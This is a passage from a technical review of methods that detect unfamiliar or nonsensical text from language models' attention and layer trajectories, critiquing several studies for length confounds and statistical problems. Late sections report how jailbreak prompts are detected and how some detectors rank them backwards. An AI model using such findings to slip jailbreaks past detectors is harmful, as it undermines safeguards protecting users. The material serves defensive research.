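The published averages and standard deviations roughly indicate how well self-attention would work as a detector. If the weights were normally distributed, RoBERTa base's last layer would separate original from unexpected tokens with an AUROC of about 0.92, while BERT's layer 9 would reach only 0.59. The first figure applies only if the operator already knows which token to check. The researchers also chose the replacements for their low probability, so the model's own probability would separate the two groups even better.

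### The shape of an attention map

Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons (2023) tested attention as an OOD detector in *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models*. They used BERT, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so every text produces 144 attention maps. Each map is a grid showing how much weight every token gives to every other token. They summarised these grids using topology, the study of shapes and how they connect.

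The method treats tokens as points and puts two of them close together if either attends strongly to the other. The distance between tokens i and j is

1 − max(w(i,j), w(j,i))

where w(i,j) is the weight that i gives to j. The software then raises a threshold from zero and connects any two tokens whose distance is below it. Suppose the closest links in a four-token sentence have distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and each one joins two separate groups. The sentence starts as four groups, becomes three at 0.2, two at 0.5 and one at 0.7. Tokens can also form a ring that encloses a hole, which lasts until links across the middle fill it. The same idea extends to hollow shapes in higher dimensions.

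The features describe how long these groups and holes last as the threshold rises. One of them, persistence entropy, measures how evenly the lifetimes are distributed. In the example, the lifetimes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 make up 14%, 36% and 50% of the total, which gives an entropy of 1.43 bits. The other two features are different measures of the lifetimes' overall size. With three features for each of four dimensions, the 144 maps yield 1,728 numbers per text.

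The reference texts were headlines and abstracts of politics and entertainment articles from HuffPost, an American news site. A text received a high OOD score if its features lay far from those of the nearest reference texts. Pollano and colleagues compared this score with one based on BERT's usual summary vector for a text. The table gives each method's AUROC with BERT without fine-tuning, using the distance to the fifth-nearest reference text.

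| OOD texts | Attention features | Summary vector |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.940 | 0.680 |
| CNN and Daily Mail news summaries | 0.572 | 0.875 |
| HuffPost business articles | 0.527 | 0.580 |

The attention features separated film reviews well but were barely better than chance on the other two sets. Training BERT to classify the reference articles as politics or entertainment made little difference to the attention features' performance, but it raised the summary vector's AUROC to 0.947 on the CNN and Daily Mail texts and 0.884 on business articles.

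Pollano and colleagues conclude that the attention features respond more to a text's structure than to its subject, and the examples support this. One of the reviews that the method flagged most confidently was full of long rows of dots, and another listed "Laugh" and "Smirk" between asterisks. With the summary vector, by contrast, film reviews were often misclassified as entertainment news.

The researchers did not control for length, and they say the method missed the news summaries because of similar length and sentence structure. Film reviews are typically a few hundred words long, while a headline and an abstract together are a few dozen. Some features depend directly on the token count. A text of n tokens starts as n groups, which merge n − 1 times, so the persistence entropy of the groups can be at most log₂(n − 1).

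In the printed example, the headline "President issues vows as tensions with China rise", one head has a persistence entropy of 3.108, which is close to this maximum. The maximum is log₂ 9, or 3.17, if each word is one token and BERT adds its usual two special tokens. The value mostly reflects the number of tokens, so a classifier that only counted tokens might separate film reviews from headlines nearly as well. The experiment does not include that baseline. It also does not show whether attention became more or less concentrated, because the score combines all the features into a distance with no direction.

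### Coherence illusions

A passage can also stop making sense without any single sentence being odd. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Context Misleads*, using ten language models whose training data included Dutch text. They reused short stories from experiments on human readers. In these stories, a word such as "again" refers back to an earlier event. In one, Megan eats one piece of fruit but not another, and the last sentence says that the next morning she "again ate an apple".

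Megan's story is coherent if she ate an apple the first time. If she ate a pear and declined an apple, the story is incoherent, but people tend to read it more easily than a version that doesn't mention an apple earlier. Psychologists call this a coherence illusion. The table shows the average surprisal of the critical phrase (here, "an apple") over 36 sets of stories for the 7-billion-parameter GEITje and the 125-million-parameter Dutch GPT-Neo.

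| Earlier in the story | Coherent? | GEITje (bits) | GPT-Neo (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ate a yellow apple, did not eat a green apple | Yes | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Ate a yellow apple, did not eat a green pear | Yes | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| Ate a yellow pear, did not eat a green apple | No | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Ate a yellow pear, did not eat a green pear | No | 17.4 | 13.3 |

The middle two rows contain the same words with "apple" and "pear" exchanged, so they differ in coherence but not in length or vocabulary. Losing coherence added 3.9 bits of surprisal for GEITje and only 0.9 for GPT-Neo. Both stories in the bottom two rows are incoherent, but removing the earlier mention of an apple added 8.9 bits for GEITje and 5.2 for GPT-Neo. In both models, whether the word had appeared before affected surprisal more than whether the story made sense.

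Takmaz and colleagues calculated attention entropy at the word "again", excluding the token's attention weight on itself and rescaling the other weights to sum to one. Calculated this way, the entropy is the same for "eggs" and for pattern A for "clouds" in the earlier example. The researchers compared the two incoherent stories in the bottom rows, using two Dutch GPT-2 models and the multilingual model EuroLLM.

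Some heads had higher entropy when the story mentioned an apple, and others had lower entropy. In the medium GPT-2 model, most of the heads that differed were in the second half of the layers. In the large GPT-2 model, the differences covered more of the layers, and in EuroLLM they were strongest in the middle layers. The two stories differ by a single noun, so they were close to the same length, although some nouns may split into more tokens than others.

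These differences cannot be a response to incoherence, because the models process text from left to right and have not yet reached "apple" when they process "again". Both stories could still continue with "ate a pear" and make sense. The entropies differ because one story has mentioned a pear and an apple, while the other has mentioned a pear twice. Comparing the middle two rows at or after "apple" would show how attention responds to lost coherence.

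The researchers also switched off the 25 heads in the medium GPT-2 model with the largest differences. Surprisal changed in the three versions of the story that mention an apple and stayed the same in the one that doesn't. This suggests that the heads help the model use the earlier mention of the apple. One would also have to switch off 25 random heads to show that these heads are special.

Takmaz and colleagues propose a third measure, called energy, which comes from research on networks that retrieve stored patterns. It is low when a token's query closely matches a key somewhere in the preceding text. If ξ is the query, x(1) to x(N) are the keys, M is the length of the longest key and β is 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the query, the energy is

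E = −(1/β) ln Σ exp(β x(i)·ξ) + ½ ξ·ξ + (1/β) ln N + ½ M²

The first and third terms combine to −(1/β) ln of the *average* of exp(β x(i)·ξ), so energy doesn't automatically rise with the number of tokens. This is an advantage over attention entropy, although a longer text could still raise the energy by containing a longer key.

High energy cannot yet serve as a sign that text makes no sense. The coherent story that mentions apples twice had the highest energy, both at "again an" and at "apple". At "apple", the story that hadn't mentioned an apple before generally had the lowest. These results are hard to interpret because coherent text should have low energy if it produces good matches. Takmaz and colleagues suggest that several matching keys raise the energy, but in the formula an extra good match increases the sum and so lowers it. The rise would have to come from another term, such as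 the length of the query, or from keys that match less well than expected.

Coherence does affect the model's internal states. A simple classifier using the final layer of the medium GPT-2 model identified which of the four versions of a story the model had processed in 71.9% of cases (23 of 32), against 25% by chance. This accuracy is probably optimistic because it comes from the training round that did best on the test stories.

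### Attention over the course of a reply

The attention studies so far examine a fixed text, but attention entropy also drifts during generation as the text gets longer. In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026) recorded attention entropy while four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The models always chose the most probable next token, so sampling added no randomness.

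Attention entropy was higher in the last fifth of the replies than in the first fifth for all four models. The growth of the context explains this well. The table below estimates, from average prompt and reply lengths, how many tokens a model could attend to in the middle of each fifth. It then compares the reported rise in entropy with the rise for a head that spreads its weight evenly, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two token counts.

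| Model | Visible tokens, first fifth | Visible tokens, last fifth | Rise for an even head | Reported rise | Reported as share of even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82 | 370 | 1.51 | 0.67 | 44% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 32 | 139 | 1.46 | 0.57 | 39% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 19 | 39 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 38% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 66 | 411 | 1.83 | 0.72 | 39% |

The last column assumes natural logarithms, but another base would change all four shares by the same factor. The models' average reply length ranged from 26 to 431 tokens, yet the rise was a similar fraction of the even-head value each time. One would expect this if attention spreads over a longer context while strong sinks keep the total low. Adeseye and colleagues likewise suggest that later tokens have to draw on more context.

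The entropy of the next-token distribution did not follow the same pattern. From the first fifth to the last, it fell by 0.39 in Llama and 0.53 in DeepSeek but rose by 0.49 in Gemma and 0.26 in Qwen, so more diffuse attention doesn't imply a less certain prediction.

The study includes no unfamiliar or nonsensical questions. An experimenter comparing replies to nonsense with replies to ordinary questions would have to use prompts of equal length and measure both sets of replies at the same token positions.

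### Internal activity as a time series

Attention weights show where a head gets its information. Researchers can also follow the values in the model's internal state from one token to the next, much as neuroscientists follow electrical activity in the brain over time. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (Ugail and Howard, 2026) does this with GPT-2-medium, which has 345 million parameters and 24 layers.

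The model generated exactly 256 tokens in each trial. At every step, the researchers recorded 32 randomly chosen values, or channels, from the internal state in each of four layers (1, 4, 7 and 10), so each trial produced 128 series of 256 numbers. They rescaled each series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which removes differences in size and leaves only the pattern over time. They then calculated two measures and combined them.

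#### Detrended fluctuation analysis

The first measure, detrended fluctuation analysis, shows whether fluctuations persist, that is, whether a channel that is above its average at one token tends to stay above average for many tokens afterwards.

1. Add up the series as it goes along, so that the value at token 10 is the sum of the first ten values.
2. Cut this running total into windows of 4 tokens.
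3. Fit a straight line to each window and measure the typical distance between the line and the data.
4. Average this distance over the windows, then repeat for windows of 8, 16 and 32 tokens.
5. Plot the logarithm of the distance against the logarithm of the window length. The slope is the Hurst exponent, H.

If the distance grows by a factor of 1.41 each time the window doubles, H is 0.5, which in theory means the fluctuations have no lasting correlation. A factor of 1.62 gives an H of 0.7, which indicates persistence. Values below 0.5 mean that highs tend to follow lows. But with windows this short, even a series of unrelated random numbers gives an H between 0.55 and 0.6, so moderate values make the fluctuations look more persistent than they are.

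Ugail and Howard averaged H over the 128 channels and converted it into a score that peaks at 0.7:

H_eff = exp(−(H − 0.7)² / (2 × 0.15²))

They chose 0.7 because brain recordings from awake people usually fall around that value, and they describe the choice as heuristic. The score treats too little and too much persistence alike, so trials with an H of 0.55 and 0.85 both score 0.61.

#### Synchronisation

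The second measure describes whether the channels rise and fall together. A filter first keeps only slow waves that repeat every 7 to 20 tokens. At each token, every channel then has a phase θ, its position in the wave, such as a peak or a trough. The overall synchronisation at token t is

R(t) = |average of exp(iθ) over the channels|

R is the length of the average arrow when each channel's phase is drawn as an arrow on a circle. It is 1 if all the channels peak together, and 0 if half of them peak while the other half are in a trough, because the arrows cancel out. The measure, M, is the standard deviation of R over the 256 tokens. Neuroscientists call this metastability, and a high value means that the channels repeatedly go in and out of sync.

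The final index, Ψ′, is the mean of H_eff and M, with each expressed as the number of standard deviations above or below its average over all trials. A trial 1 standard deviation above average on H_eff and 0.2 below on M would get an index of 0.4.

#### Five conditions

Ugail and Howard ran 15 trials in each of five conditions, three with the standard model and two with a damaged one. In the table, temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and the last column gives the average index with its standard error.

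| Condition | Prompts and changes | Temperature | H | M | Index Ψ′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Proofs, puzzles and plans | 1.0 | 0.721 | 0.041 | 0.411 ± 0.077 |
| Repetition | Instructions to repeat a word or phrase | 0.7 | 0.672 | 0.039 | −0.575 ± 0.098 |
| Noisy | Same prompts as for reasoning | 2.5 | 0.691 | 0.040 | −0.194 ± 0.063 |
| Pruned heads | Same prompts, 12 of 16 heads removed in the top four layers | 1.0 | 0.722 | 0.039 | 0.167 ± 0.088 |
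| Noisy weights | Same prompts, random noise added to weights in the top four layers | 1.0 | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.191 ± 0.078 |

The researchers compared pairs of conditions using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their typical standard deviation. The largest reported d was 1.82, between reasoning and noisy output. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, this would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.90. The d was 0.90 for reasoning against repetition, 0.60 against pruned heads and 0.58 against noisy weights. Only the difference between reasoning and noisy output remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

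### What the GPT-2 experiment measured

The noisy condition used the same sensible prompts as the reasoning condition but sampled tokens at a higher temperature. A token that is 148 times as probable as another at a temperature of 1.0 is only about 7 times as probable at 2.5. The model could also choose from the 200 most probable tokens at each step, compared with 50 in the reasoning condition. The output becomes disordered because the sampling procedure keeps picking unlikely tokens.

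After a while the model is reading its own disordered text, so the condition gives some evidence of how activity changes over unusual tokens. But this effect is mixed with that of the sampling settings, and the condition cannot show how the model would respond to nonsense from a user. The repetition condition has a similar problem, since its prompts and temperature both differ from those for reasoning.

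In the two damaged conditions, any difference in recorded activity from the intact model must come from the generated text. The damage was in layers 20 to 23, counting from 0, while all the recordings came from layer 10 or below. Damage to later layers can affect earlier ones only by changing which tokens the model generates, because those tokens pass through the earlier layers at the next step. When Ugail and Howard used only layers 1 and 4, the model with pruned heads even had a higher index than the intact one (0.444 against 0.196), which they also attribute to altered text. Features of the output such as repetitiveness or vocabulary might also explain the other differences, and Ugail and Howard acknowledge that their design does not separate these factors.

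The synchronisation measure may contain very little information. If the 128 channels had completely unrelated phases, the standard deviation of R would be about

√((4 − π) / (4 × 128)) = 0.041

Average M was between 0.039 and 0.041 in the five conditions, which is what one would expect if the channels did not coordinate at all. Rescaling hides this because it turns tiny differences in M into differences of a standard deviation or more whenever the variation between trials is also tiny.

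The statistics also have problems. The 15 trials in each condition drew at random from only 10 prompts, so each condition used about 8 different prompts on average, some of them several times. The tests treat all 15 trials as independent, which can make a difference look more certain than it is. The published figures are also inconsistent. The averages and standard errors in the table imply a t-statistic of about 7.9 for reasoning against repetition, but the paper gives 2.48. They also imply an F-statistic of about 22.6 for the test across all five conditions, but the paper reports 3.75. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the effect sizes are provisional.

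Finally, each index score is calculated relative to the 75 trials in the experiment, so adding a sixth condition would change every score even if the existing recordings stayed the same. To score a single new prompt, an operator would first have to take fixed averages and standard deviations from a reference set.

### Testing unfamiliar text directly

A better experiment would record GPT-2-medium's activity while it processes fixed texts of exactly 256 tokens, without generating new text. One group would be ordinary passages, and another would be the same passages with their tokens shuffled, which keeps the token count and word frequencies the same. Further groups could use invented words in grammatical sentences, or tokens drawn at random. Each passage would appear only once per group, and a separate set of ordinary texts would set the scale of the index.

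Two controls would show where any difference comes from. To test the synchronisation measure, M, the experimenter could shift each channel by a different random number of tokens. This keeps each channel's rhythm but removes any coordination between channels, so M should change if the original channels were coordinated. To test the persistence measure, H, the experimenter could apply the same analysis to the token vectors before they enter the first layer. Ordinary text stays on a topic for many tokens and shuffled text does not, so H might differ between them before the model processes anything.

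Testing how a nonsense prompt affects the reply requires a separate experiment. The model would continue ordinary and nonsensical prompts of the same length, at the same temperature and for the same number of tokens. The experimenter would then compare replies that are equally repetitive and equally predictable. Otherwise, if the model fell into a loop after a nonsense prompt, the comparison would reproduce the difference between reasoning and repetition.

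## Does the path through the layers separate unfamiliar text from ordinary text?

A settling depth reduces an input's trajectory through a model's layers to one layer number. Other methods use the whole trajectory, and they separate several kinds of unfamiliar text from a reference set. But some of the separation comes from prompt length, and the usual way of scoring a trajectory can miss differences that labelled examples reveal.

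Two inputs can reach the same final state by different routes. Suppose a model has three layers and each state is a pair of numbers. One input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and another moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), (2, −1) and (3, 0). A detector that uses only the last layer cannot distinguish them, but one that adds up the lengths of the steps can, because the totals are 3 and about 5.1.

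In a real model, each state has hundreds or thousands of values, and every layer produces one state per token. Anyone designing a trajectory method therefore has to choose which tokens to use, what to measure at each step, and how to compare the result with ordinary text.

### Smoothness between layers

A layer transforms a state smoothly if a small nudge to the incoming vector changes the outgoing vector only slightly. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, proposed that training makes these steps smoother for familiar text than for unfamiliar text. Their score for the step from layer ℓ to the next is

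φ(ℓ) = Σ (∂h(i, ℓ+1) / ∂h(j, ℓ))², summed over all i and j

where h(i, ℓ) is the i-th value of the state at layer ℓ. Each term is the squared sensitivity of one outgoing value to one incoming value. If a layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, the score is 2² + 0.5² = 4.25. A higher score means a less smooth step.

Calculating every sensitivity would take hundreds of passes per layer, so the researchers estimated the sum. They chose a random direction v for the nudge, measured the response along a random direction w, and squared it. In the example, if each entry of v and w is randomly 1 or −1, the response is equally likely to be 2.5 or 1.5 in size, and the average of the squares is exactly 4.25. The experiments used 50 pairs of directions drawn from a normal distribution.

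Jelenić and colleagues tested RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two BERT-style models, after training them on eight text classification tasks. The reference texts came from the classification task, and the OOD texts came from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a varied collection of sentences. The table compares the smoothness of the final step with two other scores. The first is the probability of the model's chosen label, where a lower value suggests an OOD text. The second is Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a text's state lies from those of the reference texts, adjusted for how much the reference states vary in each direction.

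| Model and reference texts | Smoothness | Label probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews (SST-2) | 0.728 | 0.717 | 0.854 |
| RoBERTa, news (AG News) | 0.620 | 0.736 | 0.826 |
| RoBERTa, patents | 0.895 | 0.702 | 0.974 |
| ELECTRA, news (AG News) | 0.803 | 0.768 | 0.861 |
| ELECTRA, patents | 0.967 | 0.786 | 0.983 |

Smoothness usually beat the other methods that need no training data. But Mahalanobis distance, which needs a reference set, beat smoothness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. An operator with a reference set would therefore usually have done better by measuring the positions of the states than the smoothness of their path through the layers.

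The researchers attribute the strong results on patents and similar datasets to the complexity of the classification task. These texts are also much longer than a typical sentence, which could contribute, but length is unlikely to explain everything. When the researchers kept only two classes of patent, the AUROC for ELECTRA fell from 0.967 to 0.717, although the texts were still patents. The AUROC for label probability rose from 0.786 to 0.932.

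Training seems to create much of the gap in smoothness between reference and OOD texts. In most cases it moved the states of reference texts more than those of OOD texts, and the gap was larger in the layers that training had changed most. A general language model not trained on the reference set may not show the same gap. The gap was small when the OOD texts resembled the reference set. With film reviews as the reference and Yelp reviews as the OOD texts, smoothness scored 0.627 for RoBERTa and 0.594 for ELECTRA.

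### Trajectory volatility

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, used trajectories because the final states for mathematical answers are often uninformative. An algebra problem and a number theory problem can both have the answer "1". If their final states are nearly the same, any useful difference has to appear in earlier layers.

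Their method averages the states of the output tokens at each layer to get one vector, y(ℓ). It then fits a normal distribution to the vectors from the reference set at that layer, with mean μ(ℓ) and covariance Σ(ℓ), and calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance

f(ℓ) = (y(ℓ) − μ(ℓ))ᵀ Σ(ℓ)⁻¹ (y(ℓ) − μ(ℓ))

The trajectory volatility score is the average change in this distance from one layer to the next:

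S = (1/L) Σ |f(ℓ) − f(ℓ−1)|

If the distances at four successive layers are 3, 4, 9 and 5, the changes are 1, 5 and 4, and the score is their average, 3.3. An output with a distance of 9 at all four layers scores 0. The method therefore detects changes in how unusual a state is, and can miss an output that is equally unusual at every layer.

The researchers trained the 32-layer Llama2-7B on 360 of the 600 arithmetic word problems in MultiArith, which was the reference set. The OOD problems came from ten other sets, five of them on harder subjects such as geometry and precalculus. Up to about layer 20, the average state changed little from layer to layer for both groups. The changes then grew, but after a few layers they shrank again for MultiArith and stayed relatively large for the OOD problems.

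Wang and colleagues call this pattern early stabilisation and suggest that the model has largely finished reasoning about familiar problems by the middle or later layers. They report that the volatility score outperformed the traditional methods they tested on mathematical reasoning.

The experiment does not separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, so the apparent difference in internal schedule may come from difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. The researchers treated a dataset as OOD if it exceeded the base model's abilities. Testing hard problems in a familiar style and easy problems in an unfamiliar style would have helped to separate the two. The score also uses the model's internal states during the answer, so it can't flag a prompt before the model starts to reply.

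### Transitions between features

The individual values in a state are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable subjects or grammatical patterns. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) used them in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* to test whether a request belongs to the subject an application is meant to handle.

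1. At each layer, convert every token's state into about 16,000 feature values and average them over the tokens.
2. Discard features that are common in all kinds of text, then keep the ten strongest.
3. In the reference set, count how often feature i at one layer occurs with feature j at the next.
4. Give a new text a high score if its pairs of features were rare in the reference set.

With C(i, j) as the count for a pair, N(i) as the total for all pairs that begin with i, and D as the number of features, the estimated probability of a transition is

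p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD)

The small constant α stops unseen pairs from having a probability of zero. The score is the average of −ln p over all 100 pairs at each step, then over all steps.

Suppose α is 0.01, D is 16,000 and N(i) is 1,000. A pair that occurred 200 times has a probability of 0.17 and contributes 1.8 to the average. An unseen pair contributes 11.7. But if feature i never appeared in the reference set, N(i) is zero and every pair that starts with it contributes 9.7. A new combination of familiar features can therefore score as more unusual than a new feature, which may matter for text that resembles nothing in the reference set.

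The table gives AUROC for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The comparison method is the likelihood ratio, which compares a text's probability under the original model with its probability under a copy trained on the reference set.

| Reference set | OOD texts | Feature transitions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.978 | 0.999 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.917 | 0.998 |
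| One news category | Other categories (average of four tests) | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Certain requests to an assistant (SNIPS) | Other types of request | 0.970 | 0.975 |
| 150 types of request (CLINC150) | Requests outside those types | 0.739 | 0.866 |

The news result is the most useful because all the texts come from the same dataset, which reduces differences in style and probably in length. The first two rows are harder to interpret. Single sentences from film reviews are much shorter than most newsgroup posts. Full reviews are closer in length, and the method did worse on them.

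Shaheen and Mendelson also compared features at a single layer with transitions between layers. An earlier version of their score, which checked whether features had appeared in the reference set, had an average AUROC of 0.845 with single layers, 0.916 with pairs of adjacent layers and 0.913 with three layers in a row. The improvement suggests that transitions add information. But a pair also contains features from two layers, so a fairer baseline would use both layers' features without linking them.

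The method's mistakes suggest that it mainly detects subject matter. With business news as the reference set, the technology articles it most confidently accepted were largely about earnings and finance, such as one that began "Gateway Reports Smaller Quarterly Loss". Accepting these articles is sensible for an application that handles business news, but it is not evidence that the model takes longer to process technology news or processes it on a different schedule.

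### A direct test with length matching

In *How Language Models Process Out-of-Distribution Inputs*, Saghir (2026) tested trajectory measures more directly by comparing inputs of similar length. Saghir argues that there are two sources of information about OOD text in models: what the text is about and how the model processes it.

The main model is Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers. Saghir also tested five others with 360 million to 7 billion parameters. In three of the four main tasks, the average lengths differ widely between groups.

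| Task | Reference set | OOD texts | Average tokens, reference | Average tokens, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Non-toxic chat messages | Toxic chat messages | 32 | 83 |
| Jailbreak | Harmless prompts | Attempts to get round a model's safety training | 103 | 331 |
| HateSpeech | Ordinary tweets | Hateful tweets | 27 | 28 |
| Spam | Ordinary text messages | Spam text messages | 21 | 51 |

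Saghir summarises each trajectory with nine numbers. Five are based on the cosine similarity between the last token's states at adjacent layers, which is 1 when the two states point in the same direction. These are the average similarity, the lowest similarity, how often it is low across all layers, how often it is low in the later half, and its value 17% of the way through the model. Two measure how the spread of the token states changes with depth. The last two measure how well the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps align, and how their relative sizes change from early to late layers.

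The detector collects these nine numbers in a vector x and calculates its Mahalanobis distance from the reference set:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector and Σ describes how the nine features vary together in the reference set. Fitting them requires no OOD examples. A larger distance always counts as "more likely OOD".

To control for length, Saghir matches the two groups within ten bins of token count, each with about the same number of inputs, and calculates the AUROC on the matched inputs. The bin for the longest prompts can still cover a wide range of lengths.

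### What changes when lengths match?

The table shows how matching affects two simpler scores. The first is the distance between a text's starting vectors, before the first layer, and those of the nearest reference texts. The second is the same distance measured on the final states, after the last layer. A baseline that only counts tokens shows how well length alone separates unfamiliar text from ordinary text.

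| Score | Task | AUROC, all lengths | AUROC, lengths matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | Spam | 0.919 | |
| Starting vectors | Spam | 0.680 | 0.442 |
| Final states | Spam | 0.861 | 0.939 |
| Token count | Jailbreak | 0.874 | |
| Starting vectors | Jailbreak | 0.759 | 0.389 |
| Final states | Jailbreak | 0.745 | 0.684 |

Without length matching, counting tokens beat both scores on both tasks. With matching, the starting vectors no longer ranked OOD texts as stranger than reference texts, so their apparent success came from differences in text length. Two published scores that use attention also fell to near chance, averaging 0.491 and 0.511 over the four tasks, as expected of measures that tend to grow with the number of visible tokens. Detection performance using the confidence scores of WildGuard, a tool for flagging harmful requests, fell from 0.80 to 0.54. The trajectory distance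 did better, averaging 0.721 with length matching.

The final states separated spam from ordinary messages better after the two were matched for length. Differences in length can hide a real difference between the groups. For example, if longer messages tend to lie closer to the reference texts, the spam messages' greater length will reduce their distance from those texts. Comparing them with ordinary messages of similar length removes this effect. However, matching also favours unusually short spam and unusually long ordinary messages, so some of the improvement could come from the change in the sample.

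Saghir claims that most trajectory features have a mathematical guarantee against length effects, but the guarantee is weak. The paper defines a feature as free of "structural" length dependence if its formula stays the same when the text gets longer. Cosine similarity meets this definition because it always compares two vectors of the same size and lies between −1 and 1, but its value can still rise or fall steadily with length.

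For measurements based on the average state, the paper proves that adding one token to a text of T tokens changes the result by at most

4KB / (T + 1)

where B is the largest possible length of a state vector and K limits how quickly the measurement can change as the states change. Each step is small for a long text, but the steps add up. Going from 16 to 64 tokens allows a total change of 5.5KB, and no two inputs of any length can differ by more than 4KB. The bound therefore says nothing about the difference between 16-token and 64-token prompts. The length-matched experiment is much better evidence.

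### The path and the end point

A trajectory is useful to a detector only if it adds information beyond the final state. Saghir compared the trajectory with the final state on six tasks, all with matched lengths. The final-state score averages the last layer's states over the tokens, then measures the distance from that average to the ten nearest reference texts.

| Task | Perplexity | End point | Trajectory distance |
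|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.409 | 0.664 | 0.590 |
| Jailbreak | 0.240 | 0.684 | 0.847 |
| HateSpeech | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.602 |
| Spam | 0.702 | 0.925 | 0.867 |
| World news against science and technology news | 0.539 | 0.924 | 0.751 |
| Jailbreak prompts from another source | 0.253 | 0.691 | 0.764 |

The end point did better on three tasks and the trajectory on the other three, with almost identical averages of 0.736 and 0.737. The trajectory's advantage was clearest for jailbreak prompts, which often use ordinary words in unusual instructions. The end point was much better for news on a different subject. Combining the two scores with fixed weights gave an average of 0.730 on the four main tasks, slightly above the 0.721 for the trajectory alone.

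Perplexity also separates jailbreak prompts from harmless prompts of similar length, but in the wrong direction. Its AUROC of 0.240 means that the jailbreak prompts usually had lower perplexity. In a separate comparison in the same paper, jailbreak prompts had higher average perplexity, 42.1 against 28.3. A few extreme prompts or the effects of length could explain the disagreement, but the paper doesn't resolve it.

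The length-matched AUROC was much higher for the final states than for the starting vectors on both Spam and Jailbreak. Saghir concludes that processing creates the OOD signal, since the starting vectors score near chance. This is convincing for Spam. On Jailbreak, however, the starting vectors' AUROC was 0.389, which is as far from chance as 0.611. They already contained some information, but the score ranked the inputs backwards. The gain from processing is therefore much smaller than the two AUROCs suggest.

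### What a distance score can miss

Saghir also trained a classifier on labelled examples of both groups to see how much information the trajectory features contain. The classifier did better than the distance score on all four main tasks.

| Task | Distance score | Labelled classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.580 | 0.669 |
| Jailbreak | 0.850 | 0.951 |
| HateSpeech | 0.605 | 0.709 |
| Spam | 0.848 | 0.858 |

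According to the paper, the classifier uses the same nine features, but a table in the appendix lists the same average, 0.797, for a set of 16, so the comparison may not be exact. The comparison still suggests that distance from the reference average does not use all the available information.

A little algebra shows one way a distance score can lose information, and how its ranking could even reverse. Rescale the features so that the reference set has its average at zero and the Mahalanobis distance becomes ordinary distance. Let z be the rescaled vector for an OOD text, let m be the average of z over the OOD group, and write z = m + e. The remainder e has an average of zero. Expanding the squared distance gives

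‖z‖² = ‖m‖² + 2m·e + ‖e‖²

The middle term disappears when we average over the group, because e averages to zero. The result is

average squared distance = ‖m‖² + average of ‖e‖²

The first part is the displacement of the group's centre, and the second is the group's spread around that centre. A tightly clustered OOD group can have a smaller average distance than the reference set even if its centre is displaced.

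One feature is enough to show the effect.

| | Values | Centre | Centre squared | Spread | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference texts | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| OOD texts | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

The OOD group's centre is 1.5 from zero, but its average squared distance is half that of the reference set. Ranking the texts by distance gives an AUROC of 0.375. Someone with labelled examples could see that OOD texts tend to have higher values and rank by the value itself, which gives an AUROC of 0.69.

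The problem can get worse as the number of features grows. With nine rescaled features, the average squared distance of the reference set is 9, because each feature contributes a variance of 1. Suppose an OOD group is displaced by 1.2 in one feature and has a variance of 0.8 in all nine. Its average squared distance is 1.2² + 9 × 0.8 = 8.64, still below 9, because the slightly smaller spread in the other eight features outweighs the shift in one. But if the values are normally distributed, the displaced feature alone would separate the groups with an AUROC of 0.81.

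A smaller average distance does not always produce a reversed ranking, because the formula describes averages and AUROC depends on order. If the reference distances were 1, 1, 1 and 5 and every OOD distance were 2, the OOD group would have the smaller average squared distance but an AUROC of 0.75. The centre and spread explain why a reversal is possible, but confirming that one occurred requires checking the actual ranking.

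An operator also can't correct the problem by looking at one input. In the example, values of 1 and 2 both lie well within the range of the reference set. Only the range of the whole group is unusually narrow, and seeing that requires a collection of inputs already known to be OOD.

### Do reversed rankings occur in practice?

None of Saghir's main results for the trajectory distance is reversed. In one appendix analysis, the full trajectory had an AUROC of 0.484 on HateSpeech. This is too close to 0.5 to count as a reversal, because an uninformative score would have a standard error of about 0.03 with 200 inputs in each group.

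The reversals were much clearer when Saghir tried seven sentence-embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector and are separate from the language model under test. On Jailbreak, their AUROCs ranged from 0.10 to 0.48, and six of the seven were below 0.3. A score of 0.10 means that model separated the two groups well but ranked them backwards, although Saghir describes these models as blind to such prompts. A tight cluster of similar jailbreak prompts could produce this result, but the paper doesn't report the spread of the two groups. These figures also appear not to control for length.

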